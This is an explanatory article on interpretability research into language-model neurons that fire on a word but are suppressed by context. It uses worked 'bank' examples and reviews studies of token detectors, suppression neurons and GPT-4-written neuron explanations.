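# Language-model neurons that fire on a word but are suppressed by context

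## What it means for a neuron to fire on a word and be suppressed by context

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It contains many thousands of simple computing units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, often try to find out what makes a single neuron respond. Sometimes a neuron seems to respond to a word, such as "bank", in many different texts. But researchers may then find texts containing "bank" where the neuron doesn't respond, or notice that its response makes the model less likely to continue the way texts about banks usually do. In that case, "the word *bank*" may be the wrong description, and something like "you might expect this, but actually not" may be closer.

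Choosing between the two descriptions requires some knowledge of how a neuron computes its activation and how the rest of the text can suppress it.

### How a word picks up its context

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a fixed vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token's position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Layers can't overwrite the stream, so a layer can remove information only by adding its negative.

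Interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of vectors. They measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the stream with the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A large positive number means the concept is present, a number near zero means it is absent, and a negative number means the stream points the other way.

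A language model starts with the same lookup vector for "bank" in "central bank" and "river bank", as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out. The paper uses a model from earlier work in which this vector is roughly an average of one vector per sense, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If most banks in the training text are financial, the vector would be closer to the financial sense before any other word has influenced it. Elhage and colleagues show that the direct path from a token's vector to the model's output mostly captures which token tends to follow which, so "Barack" by itself already makes "Obama" a more likely prediction. Every word has a default meaning and default predictions like these, and they will sometimes be wrong.

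The correction has to come from attention, because attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. In the models discussed here, they move it only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. At the word "bank" in "the bank of the river", no neuron can yet have any information about the river. *ICA Lens* (2026) followed four uses of "bank" in a single paragraph through the layers of GPT-2 Small, an older, much-studied OpenAI model. The four uses shared a common state until context separated them, and the words to the left of "bank" were enough to begin the separation.

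### From the residual stream to an activation

Between the attention layers sit the feed-forward or MLP layers, which hold the neurons. An MLP neuron works only on the stream at its own position, so whatever it picks up about the surrounding text got there through attention. It computes one number, its activation:

activation = f(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the residual stream, w_in is the neuron's input weights (the vector it compares with the stream), b is a fixed number called the bias, and f is a simple function discussed below. The neuron then adds the vector

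activation × w_out

to the stream, where w_out is its output weights. Training fixes w_in, b and w_out. Only the activation changes from text to text, and the neuron "fires" when the activation is large.

The oldest common choice for f is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU neuron is either silent or positive. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines a smoothed version, GELU, as z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is almost the same as ReLU for large inputs. For inputs a little below zero, it gives small negative values, never lower than about −0.17, so a GELU neuron that looks silent may be contributing slightly.

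Gated neurons differ more because they have two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and multiply the results. In the SwiGLU variant, the activation is Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish is another smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or negative, and the neuron can add or subtract its output vector. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) found that gated layers predicted held-out text somewhat better than ReLU and GELU layers of the same size, but did not explain why. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

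The two factors have four possible combinations of signs, and a pattern can appear in any of them. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing gated neurons, describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights favor the word "again". Its activations were clearly related to "again" only when both factors were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. These activations are positive but small, because Swish stays close to zero for negative inputs, so anyone who looked only at the neuron's largest activations would have missed the pattern.

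### Splitting the sum

Because the stream is a sum, the number that goes into f is a sum as well:

w_in · x + b = (part from the current word) + (part from context) + b

The first part comes from the word's own lookup vector, and the second from what attention has brought in from the other tokens. A neuron can respond to a word in some contexts and not in others without any special mechanism, as long as the first part is positive and the second is negative enough in some texts to cancel it.

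The split between word and context is cleanest in the first layer. In later layers, earlier neurons have already combined the two, so assigning a contribution to one part or the other is a matter of judgment. Even in the first layer the split is not exact, because the model rescales the stream before the neurons receive it, and how much a head attends to each earlier token depends partly on the current word. Despite these complications, Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, held the current word fixed and approximated the context part for first-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small as a sum over the surrounding tokens.

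Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −2 and gets +4 from the word "bank", −3 from a context about money, and +1 from a context about rivers.

| Text (invented) | Word | Context | Bias | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money: "She deposited her wages at the **bank**" | +4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Neutral: "We walked past the **bank**" | +4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| River: "The canoe drifted towards the **bank**" | +4 | +1 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
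| River, no "bank": "The canoe drifted towards the **reeds**" | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, river talk alone does not make the neuron fire, so the word is necessary and the neuron is not a detector of rivers. The word isn't sufficient either, because money talk cancels its effect. This arrangement is sometimes called push-pull, because one kind of evidence raises the activation and the opposite kind lowers it. The effect of context is uneven here, since money talk lowers the activation strongly and river talk raises it only weakly.

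The bias also affects when the neuron fires. At −2, it responds to "bank" unless the context confirms the money sense, so it fires even in the neutral text, which contains no evidence against the financial reading. Changing the bias to −4, with the word weight and context weights unchanged, makes the four activations 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the neuron fires only when the context actively favors a river.

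The neuron adds up the evidence from the context, whether or not it is relevant. One sentence in the *ICA Lens* paragraph goes from a bank with counters and vaults to a bank of earth that holds back a river, and the word "river" comes after the second "bank". At that second "bank", the earlier text is mostly about money, so the invented neuron would probably not fire, even though the word refers to a river bank.

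A gated neuron could combine the same evidence differently. Suppose w_gate responds to the word "bank" with strength 4, and w_in responds only to the context, at −3 for money and +1 for rivers, with no bias. Swish(4) is about 3.9, so the activation is roughly −12 in the money text, 0 in the neutral one and 3.9 in the river text. Without "bank", the gate and the activation are both zero. In the money text, this neuron is strongly active with the opposite sign from the river text, rather than silent.

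### Suppression at the input and at the output

The invented neuron needs an output vector to have any effect. Suppose the ReLU version, with its bias of −2, has one that points directly away from a "financial institution" direction, so that each unit of activation subtracts one unit of that meaning. If the lookup vector for "bank" carries 3 units of it, then, ignoring the rest of the model, 3 units remain in the money text, 1 in the neutral text and none in the river text.

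The word "suppression" now refers to two different events. In the money text, context lowers the neuron's activation even though its word is present, which is input-side suppression. In the river text, the neuron fires and its output reduces a meaning that the word would otherwise have added, which is output-side suppression. This neuron shows both, in different texts, but either can occur without the other. For example, a neuron that fires at every "bank" and always subtracts a little of the finance meaning shows only output-side suppression, while one that stops firing in money texts and otherwise adds a "river edge" direction shows only input-side suppression.

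They also require different evidence. Recorded activations can reveal the first but not the second, which depends on w_out and on what later layers do with it. Both differ from depletion, the term that *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses for neurons that remove the direction they detect. The invented neuron detects "bank" without money and removes the finance direction, which need not be the direction it detects.

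Output-side suppression does occur in real models, for example when they process negation. After "The capital of France is not", the model has to make the answer "Paris" less likely. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traced how negation affects the prediction and found attention heads and MLP neurons that suppress the original answer, alongside components that promote the general category of answer or particular alternatives. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise found that two processes work together, one constructing the negated concept and the other suppressing the original. The word "signal" therefore needs some care, because a neuron can pass on the information that the usual meaning fails here, for later layers to use, without removing that meaning, or it can remove the meaning and pass on nothing else.

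### When suppression amounts to contradiction

A neuron that fires on a word, but not in certain contexts, doesn't necessarily signal that the word's usual meaning fails. The interpretation depends on which contexts suppress the neuron. Suppose the two context weights in the example were swapped, so that rivers contribute −3 and money +1. The neuron would then give 3 in the money text, 2 in the neutral text and 0 in the river text. It would still fire on *bank* but not in certain contexts, yet nobody would say that it signals a violated expectation.

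| Contexts that silence the neuron | With "bank" | Where it still fires | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that support the usual meaning | Money | Unusual uses | Marks unusual uses; may signal a contradiction |
| Those that contradict the usual meaning | Rivers | Ordinary uses | Merely detects the usual sense |

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found neurons in GPT-2 that respond selectively to one sense of a word, and others that don't distinguish between senses. It then ablated (disabled) neurons of each kind to see what changed. Ablating the neurons selective for the financial sense of "bank" made the model worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions, but no worse on sentences about river banks. Ablating the sense-blind neurons had little effect on either. The selective neurons resemble those in the second row of the table, since they respond to a word depending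 on its context, and the result gives no reason to invoke contradiction to explain them.

A neuron that belongs in the first row may simply detect one other sense of the word, rather than any departure from the usual sense. If "bank" had only its financial and river senses, "*bank*, but not the financial kind" and "*bank*, the river kind" would pick out the same texts, and we could not distinguish them by the neuron's activations. A third sense makes a test possible. When an aircraft goes into a steep bank, a neuron that marks departures from the usual meaning should fire, while a detector of river banks should not. With the numbers given earlier, and assuming that words about flying neither raise nor lower the activation, the invented neuron reaches 2 in such a text with a bias of −2, and 0 with a bias of −4. Only the version with a bias of −2 generalizes to a new unusual sense, but the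 same bias also makes it fire in neutral texts.

All of this depends on knowing the word's usual meaning, which we have to determine without looking at the neuron. Otherwise, it is too easy to look at where the neuron fires and call those uses unusual. We could count how often each meaning appears in the training text, or check what the model predicts after the word when there is little other context.

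### Where the two explanations part

A *keyword explanation* holds that a neuron fires on a given word or set of words regardless of context. A *contradiction explanation* holds that the neuron signals that a word's usual meaning or continuation does not hold, or is unlikely, in this context. The phrase "You might expect this, but actually not" describes the second idea informally. It is not an established technical term and has no known source paper. Work on suppression neurons, which lower the model's predictions for a specific set of tokens, comes close to this idea. Gurnee and colleagues, quoted by Gerstner and Schütze, observed that these neurons seem to activate when a token from the set is "plausible but not certain" to come next. This is a weaker condition than contradiction, because a continuation can be uncertain even when nothing in the text counts against it.

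The keyword explanation makes the stronger prediction about activations. The activation should stay about the same when only the text before the word changes, and fall sharply when only the word changes. A neuron whose activation drops from 3 to 2.5 in texts about money is still described fairly well by its keyword, but one that drops from 3 to 0 is not. The contradiction explanation predicts that the activation will increase with the conflict between word and context, so it should be low where the text supports the word's usual meaning and high where the text points to another meaning.

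The keyword and contradiction explanations make the same predictions for many texts. Both predict that the neuron fires at the "bank" the canoe drifts towards and stays silent at the reeds. They differ on the money text, where "bank" has its usual meaning and only the keyword explanation predicts firing. If the contradiction explanation is right, a collection of the neuron's strongest activations will not include that text. Every example in the collection will contain "bank", so the keyword explanation will seem to fit perfectly.

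The neuron's output provides a separate check. A keyword explanation covers only when the neuron fires. If a contradiction explanation is right, we would also expect firing to weaken the word's usual meaning or continuation, strengthen an alternative, or at least produce a signal that later layers use to do one of these. If the invented neuron turned out to *add* the financial direction when "bank" means a river bank, its activations would still fit the contradiction explanation, but its output would be evidence against it.

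## What neurons respond to across large samples of text

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running the model over a corpus (a large collection of documents) of ordinary text and recording the neuron's activation at every token. They then read the passages with the highest activations, often the top 10 or 20, and look for something they have in common. If the highest activations all fall on "bank", the obvious label for the neuron is "bank".

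Looking at what a neuron responds to across a large sample of text takes little compute, works for every neuron in a model, and doesn't require guessing in advance what the neuron detects. But it favors keyword explanations, even when they are wrong.

### What a list of top examples leaves out

Suppose the invented neuron from the previous section, with its bias of −2, is run on a corpus that contains "bank" 1,000 times: 600 in texts about money, 300 in neutral texts and 100 in texts about rivers. It fires on the 400 neutral and river cases, and its 20 highest activations all come from river texts. Someone reading those 20 passages would probably label the neuron "bank" or, with more care, "river bank". "Bank" wrongly includes the 600 money cases, where the neuron is silent, while "river bank" leaves out the 300 neutral cases, where it fires a little less strongly than in river texts. The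 money cases are at the bottom of the ranking, among millions of unrelated tokens.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe the problem using two proportions: the share of the neuron's high activations that fit the label, and the share of the label's occurrences at which the neuron fires. For the invented neuron and the label "bank", these are 100% and 40%. Asking people whether the top examples fit a label measures only the first. The paper gives the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. The label "animal" gets a perfect score on the first proportion, just as "pet" does, although it is much too broad. A keyword explanation is also too broad when context silences the neuron, as "bank" is for a neuron that fires on "*bank*, except in texts about money".

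### How the choice of corpus can create a pattern

The top examples also depend on which texts the researcher used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT, a Google model that turns sentences into vectors, over four collections of text. The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three collections, and any one of these patterns would have looked like good evidence for a label. In Quora questions, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

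To see how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for real neurons, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

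These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector rather than MLP neurons. MLP neurons may do better than random directions, because the function f applies to each neuron separately and so sets individual neurons apart from other directions. But the choice of text matters for them too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined an MLP neuron in the smallest model of Pythia, a family of open research models. In 300 million tokens of text, the neuron fired on many unrelated phrases. In a different sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were on the letters "he" inside German words beginning with "Schönhe".

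A corpus of travel writing would be especially misleading for the invented neuron. If almost every "bank" in it meant a river bank, the neuron would fire on nearly every occurrence of the word, and even a researcher who counted the occurrences where it didn't fire would accept the keyword explanation. In a corpus of financial news, the same neuron would hardly ever fire. A fair comparison requires a corpus with many usual and many unusual uses of the word.

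### Neurons that fire on a word in nearly every context

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did count the silent cases. They studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OPT neurons use ReLU, and the researchers recorded only whether each one was active or zero. Using more than 5 million tokens of text, they searched the first half of each model for "token detectors" in three steps:

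1. Keep a neuron if five or fewer different tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones that activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Keep the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors, most of which responded to variants of a single word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. Larger models had more detectors. In the smaller models, the number per layer rose and then fell with depth, whereas models with 13 billion parameters or more had many detectors from the first layer. Each layer of the largest model covered at most about 1,500 different tokens, but all the layers together covered more than 10,000, because each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not.

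The researchers then compared each detector's output weights, which determine what it writes to the residual stream, with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This gives a rough idea of which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. The detectors promoted plausible next tokens, as expected, but in more than 80% of cases the output also pointed away from the tokens that had triggered the neuron. A detector for a word therefore tends to remove information about that word. Voita and colleagues' explanation is that the model clears away the old information because the stream begins as a description of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one.

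The keyword explanation does well on both proportions for these neurons. They also show output-side suppression, but it is unrelated to contradiction. A token detector removes its word whether or not the word has its usual meaning, so the removal alone is not evidence for "you might expect this, but actually not".

The study can't show how many neurons are silenced by context, because its second step excludes them. The invented neuron passes the first step, since all its activations fall on "bank", but fails the second, since it fires on only 40% of the word's occurrences. Context could still have some effect on the 5,351 detectors. If an unusual use makes up 3% of a word's occurrences, a neuron could be silent in all of those cases and still qualify. Context could also reduce a detector's activation from 3 to 0.5 without changing the record, because both values count as active.

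### Neurons that need more than the word

Other neurons respond to a word only when it has particular neighbors. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found many of these with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is French, from a model's activations. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons, and limiting it to one identifies the neuron that best predicts the property by itself. The researchers tested more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

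One set of probes dealt with 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. The researchers compared texts containing the full compound with texts containing only one of its words, next to some other word. Many single neurons separated the two almost perfectly. In a wider range of text, however, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably detected "social security", but adding the activations of three of them separated it from nearly everything else. This is an example of superposition, in which concepts share neurons.

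A neuron like this is silent at most uses of "security", but perhaps not because context suppresses it. If the bias is negative enough, "security" can't activate the neuron by itself, and the added input from "social" takes the sum above zero. Consistent with this, the researchers found that large input weights and strongly negative biases tend to occur together in early layers, where they think the model assembles words into phrases.

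Context neurons respond to a particular kind of text, usually firing on most of its tokens. One such neuron, in the 1-billion-parameter model, fired on the word "return" only in code in the programming language Go, although many other languages use the same word. The label "Go code" covers this neuron's activations on "return" and on other words. It is also simpler than saying that Python or Java suppresses the neuron, which someone who looked only at "return" might conclude. The label still has exceptions, since many of the code neurons did not fire inside comments.

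Whether a neuron fires on a word can also depend on grammar. In the largest of the models, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, and another that fired on all passive verbs and on some neighboring words. Passive verbs are ordinary, so the first neuron's failure to fire on them doesn't suggest that it responds to how expected a word is.

Sampling can also make sparse probing misleading. When researchers compared the titles of scientific papers with random other tokens, one neuron seemed to detect the titles very well. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section titles, which were so rare among the random tokens that they barely affected the score. An unusual sense of a word could go unnoticed in a probe's results for the same reason.

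### Neurons that lower a prediction

A pattern found in one model might be an accident of its training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same neurons appear in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other copies. They then subtracted the correlation expected with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. Only 1–5% of neurons met this standard, with 1,253 of 98,304 (1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4.16% in the small one.

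The most common universal neurons, mostly in the first two layers, fired on one word or piece of a word and almost nowhere else. Some responded differently to "on" as a whole word and as part of a longer one, so even these simple neurons could depend slightly on context. Their recurrence is good evidence that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show whether the keyword or the contradiction explanation is right. Five copies of the invented neuron, all silent in texts about money, would correlate perfectly with one another under either explanation.

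Other universal neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the next token. They include the suppression neurons mentioned earlier and prediction neurons, which raise the probability of a particular set of tokens and have little effect on most others. For example, some neurons in GPT-2 raise the probability of numbers that look like years, from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. All five copies showed this pattern, as did Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

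Here the relevant word is one that may come next, rather than one already in the text, so "you might expect this" refers to the model's own prediction. The year-suppressing neurons fired far more often when the next token was a year. This is the basis for Gurnee and colleagues' intuition, quoted earlier, that such neurons fire when a token from their set is "plausible but not certain". They suggest that several neurons, some raising the probability of a year and some lowering it, make different errors and together give a better-calibrated estimate.

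The neuron is most likely to fire when the year does come, which seems to count against "but actually not". But the comparison is not quite fair, because at most points in a text there is no reason to expect a year, so a neuron that fires wherever a year is possible will fire more often before years than before other tokens. A better test would compare places where the model's prediction just before the neuron's layer gives a year the same probability. If the neuron fires more often in those places when no year follows, its firing is evidence against a year. If it fires equally often either way, it only makes the model less confident.

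A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a newer model, comes closer to contradiction. It lowers the probability of "again" when its activation is positive. Gerstner and Schütze searched 20 million tokens for its strongest activations. The strongest positive ones were often on punctuation where the next word was "meanwhile" or "instead". The researchers suggest that the neuron suppresses "again" because that word resembles the ones that fit. However, they had chosen neurons they expected to be interpretable, and this one also had strong negative activations in places with no obvious connection to "again".

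### Larger and newer models

Most of this work used models that are small or old by today's standards, and Gerstner and Schütze doubt that all of it carries over to gated models. In OPT, the neurons that detect a token and then remove it are in the early layers, while in the gated models they studied, neurons that remove what they detect are mostly in later layers.

The figure of 1–5% has held up for GPT-2, but it depends heavily on the cutoff used to call a neuron universal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of the small model through training and found that the universal share grew from 4.7% to 5.7% when they required an excess correlation of 0.5. More than 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at the next stage they checked. At the last stage, lowering the cutoff to 0.4 increased the share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6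 reduced the share to 2.4%.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to models with about 30 billion parameters. They compared neurons across model families, including the gated Qwen2.5, and counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match over about 10 million tokens. They estimated that a model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many shared ones. The shared neurons in larger models affected narrower sets of tokens, and their top examples came more often from code and mathematics.

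The same study compares two neurons that both fired on JavaScript code in the original corpus. The researchers used each neuron to pick out the JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages and scored the results with F1, which combines the two proportions discussed above and equals 1 when both are perfect. The shared neuron scored 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for a random choice, apparently because it responded to web programming more generally. So larger models do seem to contain some very selective neurons, but firing on the right kind of text isn't enough to identify them. Dravid and colleagues did not check, word by word, how often a shared neuron fails to fire when its word is present.

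Suppression neurons also appear in many models other than GPT-2. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that they were most concentrated in the final layers of all 11 models it examined. They were particularly common in Microsoft's Phi models, where they made up as much as a quarter of a layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of them, the prediction and suppression neurons were in the final layers, which run only once.

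A few recent studies report where neurons are silent. *Darkness Visible* (2026), which used 512,000 tokens, describes a GPT-2 neuron that fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause but is silent at clause boundaries. Its firing rate is 88.4%, and for a neuron active this often, the silences are more informative than a list of top examples, which is of little use. Here the silences seem to follow sentence structure rather than any conflict between a word and its context.

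### Three causes of silence

Even if the corpus is varied and the record includes every "bank" at which the neuron stayed silent, the silence can have several causes. The three invented ReLU neurons below all have a bias of −4 and the same activations at "bank", which are 0 in the money and neutral texts and 1 in the river text. The last three columns show the sums that go into ReLU.

| Cause of the silence in the money text | What the neuron receives | Money | Neutral | River |
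|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context lowers the activation | +4 from "bank", −3 from money, +1 from rivers | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| The word alone doesn't pass the threshold | +4 from "bank", +1 from rivers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The word has another meaning | +5 when the model has recognized a river's edge | −4 | −4 | 1 |

Only the first neuron shows input-side suppression. Text about money neither excites nor inhibits the second, which stays silent because it lacks supporting input. The third detects a river's edge, which is absent from the money text. *What is Missing?* (2026) criticizes explanation methods that use only activations after ReLU because a concept that inhibits a neuron and a concept that merely fails to activate it both show up as zero.

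Recording the sums would help, but a negative sum alone doesn't show that context lowered it. In the original example, with a bias of −2, the sum was −1 both at "bank" in the money text and at "reeds" in the river text, although context had lowered only the first. Comparing the sums for the same word in different texts is more useful, but in a natural corpus those texts differ in many ways besides topic, such as length, style and the words right next to "bank".

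Two papers correct for some of these differences. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which deals with computer code, sorts tokens into 20 groups by their type and position in the prompt, then measures how far a neuron's activation departs from its usual level in that group. This prevents an ordinary effect of position from looking like an effect of meaning, but two tokens in the same group can still be different words. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a neuron's firing correlates with the general topic, so almost any nearby token will seem to explain it a little. It therefore uses tokens a few dozen places further back as a baseline. Even with this correction, the paper concludes that the contexts in which a neuron fires describe its behavior but do not show what causes it.

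A researcher can sometimes identify the third neuron in the table from a corpus, because a detector of river edges should also fire at words like "shore". The first two are harder to tell apart because both need the word "bank" and fire only in texts about rivers. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to add or remove only the talk about money and see whether the sum at "bank" changes.

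## Testing keyword explanations with controlled text

A researcher can test a keyword explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Language models can now write the explanations and make the predictions for every neuron in another model. However, the passages in these tests rarely include the keyword in a context that suppresses the neuron. Researchers can include such contexts by writing the test sentences themselves.

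### Explanations written and scored by GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. That model has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the method, which has three steps:

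1. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and found the five that contained the neuron's highest activations. GPT-4 read these five, with the activation listed beside every token, and wrote a short explanation such as "days of the week".
2. Working only from the explanation, GPT-4 then predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of some other excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
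3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions that have nothing to do with the neuron score about 0.

Most explanations scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700. Either figure is well under 1% of the neurons. The best-explained neurons were mostly in the first few layers, where simple token detectors are common.

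Bills and colleagues could raise the scores by revising the explanations. GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation to fit the results. This step comes closest to a controlled test, but it depends on which counterexamples GPT-4 suggests. If the explanation is "bank", a sentence about a shore that doesn't contain the word would only test whether the neuron also fires on other words. To reveal suppression, GPT-4 would have to suggest sentences that contain "bank" but might not activate the neuron.

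The researchers also made 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns designed by hand to fit a role chosen in advance. Since they knew the right answer, they could check whether GPT-4 found it. In a similar puzzle, an artificial neuron could fire on "bank" in texts about rivers but not in texts about money. This would test whether a system that writes explanations can work out the rule when the examples show it. The puzzles can't show how often real neurons follow such a rule.

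The paper's credits attribute two real neurons with suggestive names to members of the team: "the pattern break neuron, and other context-sensitive neurons" to Steven Bills, and the "don't stop" neuron to Leo Gao. If the pattern break neuron is sensitive to context, a plain keyword explanation probably doesn't fit it. But a pattern can break without any word losing its usual meaning, so the name is weak evidence for a contradiction explanation. The name "don't stop" is even less informative, since it could refer to the text that activates the neuron or to the neuron's effect on what comes next.

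### How a wrong explanation can get a high score

Suppose a word occurs 50 times in a 1,000-token text, and a neuron fires on 40 of those occurrences and nowhere else.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Word present | 40 | 10 |
| Word absent | 0 | 950 |

The rule "fires on this word" is correct for 990 tokens, or 99%. The neuron fires only on the word, so the rule has full recall. The neuron fires at 80% of the word's occurrences, so the rule's precision is 80%. If we count firing as 1 and silence as 0, the correlation between the rule and the neuron is 0.89, which would put the explanation among the best that Bills and colleagues obtained.

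But the keyword rule is wrong about the 10 silent uses, which are the only tokens on which the keyword and contradiction explanations disagree. A contradiction explanation that got all 10 right would raise the accuracy from 99% to 100%. Scoring both explanations only on the 50 occurrences of the word would widen the gap to 80% against 100%. The keyword rule's correlation would be undefined on those occurrences, because it predicts the same activation for all of them.

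In practice, the scoring is less likely to include the silent uses than this example suggests. According to Huang and colleagues, the scores came from only 10 excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five rarely include a silent use, since a context that silences the neuron won't produce a top activation. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "bank", the chance that any of the five random ones contains it is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues make the same calculation for a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about 2001, but it would probably get a perfect score because "2001" is so unlikely to appear in the excerpts.

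The format in which GPT-4 sees the excerpts can also hide a silent use. Lee and colleagues tried four shorter formats, and the one that did best overall gives the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron strongly. If "bank" occurs twice in an excerpt and the neuron fires on only one of them, the list doesn't show which. The original format did, because it gave the activation at every token. Losing this information didn't significantly lower the average score on randomly chosen neurons. The shorter format raised it from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations and made no significant difference with GPT-4.

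OpenAI acknowledges that even high-scoring explanations "are simply describing a correlation" and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. It also notes that the explanations don't cover a neuron's effects. For example, a neuron that fires on periods might lead the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences.

Bills and colleagues compared explanations in words with a baseline that predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone, which amounts to a keyword explanation in numerical form. If the baseline does badly and an explanation in words does well, the neuron must depend on something besides the current token. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, found "many non-trivial neurons" this way, including some that respond to similes. OpenAI's *Automated interpretability* (2023), the paper's code and data collection, links to a list of neurons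 whose activation is predicted well by explanations but poorly by the current token. The comparison can show that context matters, but the neuron may need that context to fire rather than be suppressed by it.

### Tests on sentences written for the purpose

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. In their observational test, they treated each explanation as a set of words and phrases, and checked whether the neuron fired on everything in the set and on nothing else.

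| Error | What happens | How the researchers looked for it | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | The neuron is silent at a word that fits the explanation | GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence around each | 36% of the words that fit |
| Type II | The neuron fires on a word that doesn't fit | They collected places in a large corpus where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the words fit | 50% of the neuron's firings |

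The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Their average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so GPT-4's explanations captured some of the neurons' actual behavior. But among these 300 neurons, explanations with higher scores from GPT-4 were not more accurate (the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1).

A neuron that context suppresses will produce Type I errors, so the 36% is the more relevant figure here. But it doesn't estimate how common suppression is, because the test sentences differed in both their words and their contexts, and either could have kept a neuron from firing. Precision was higher for explanations based on a word's form, such as its spelling (0.78, against 0.62 for the others), which suggests that some of the errors came from explanations that put too many words into one category.

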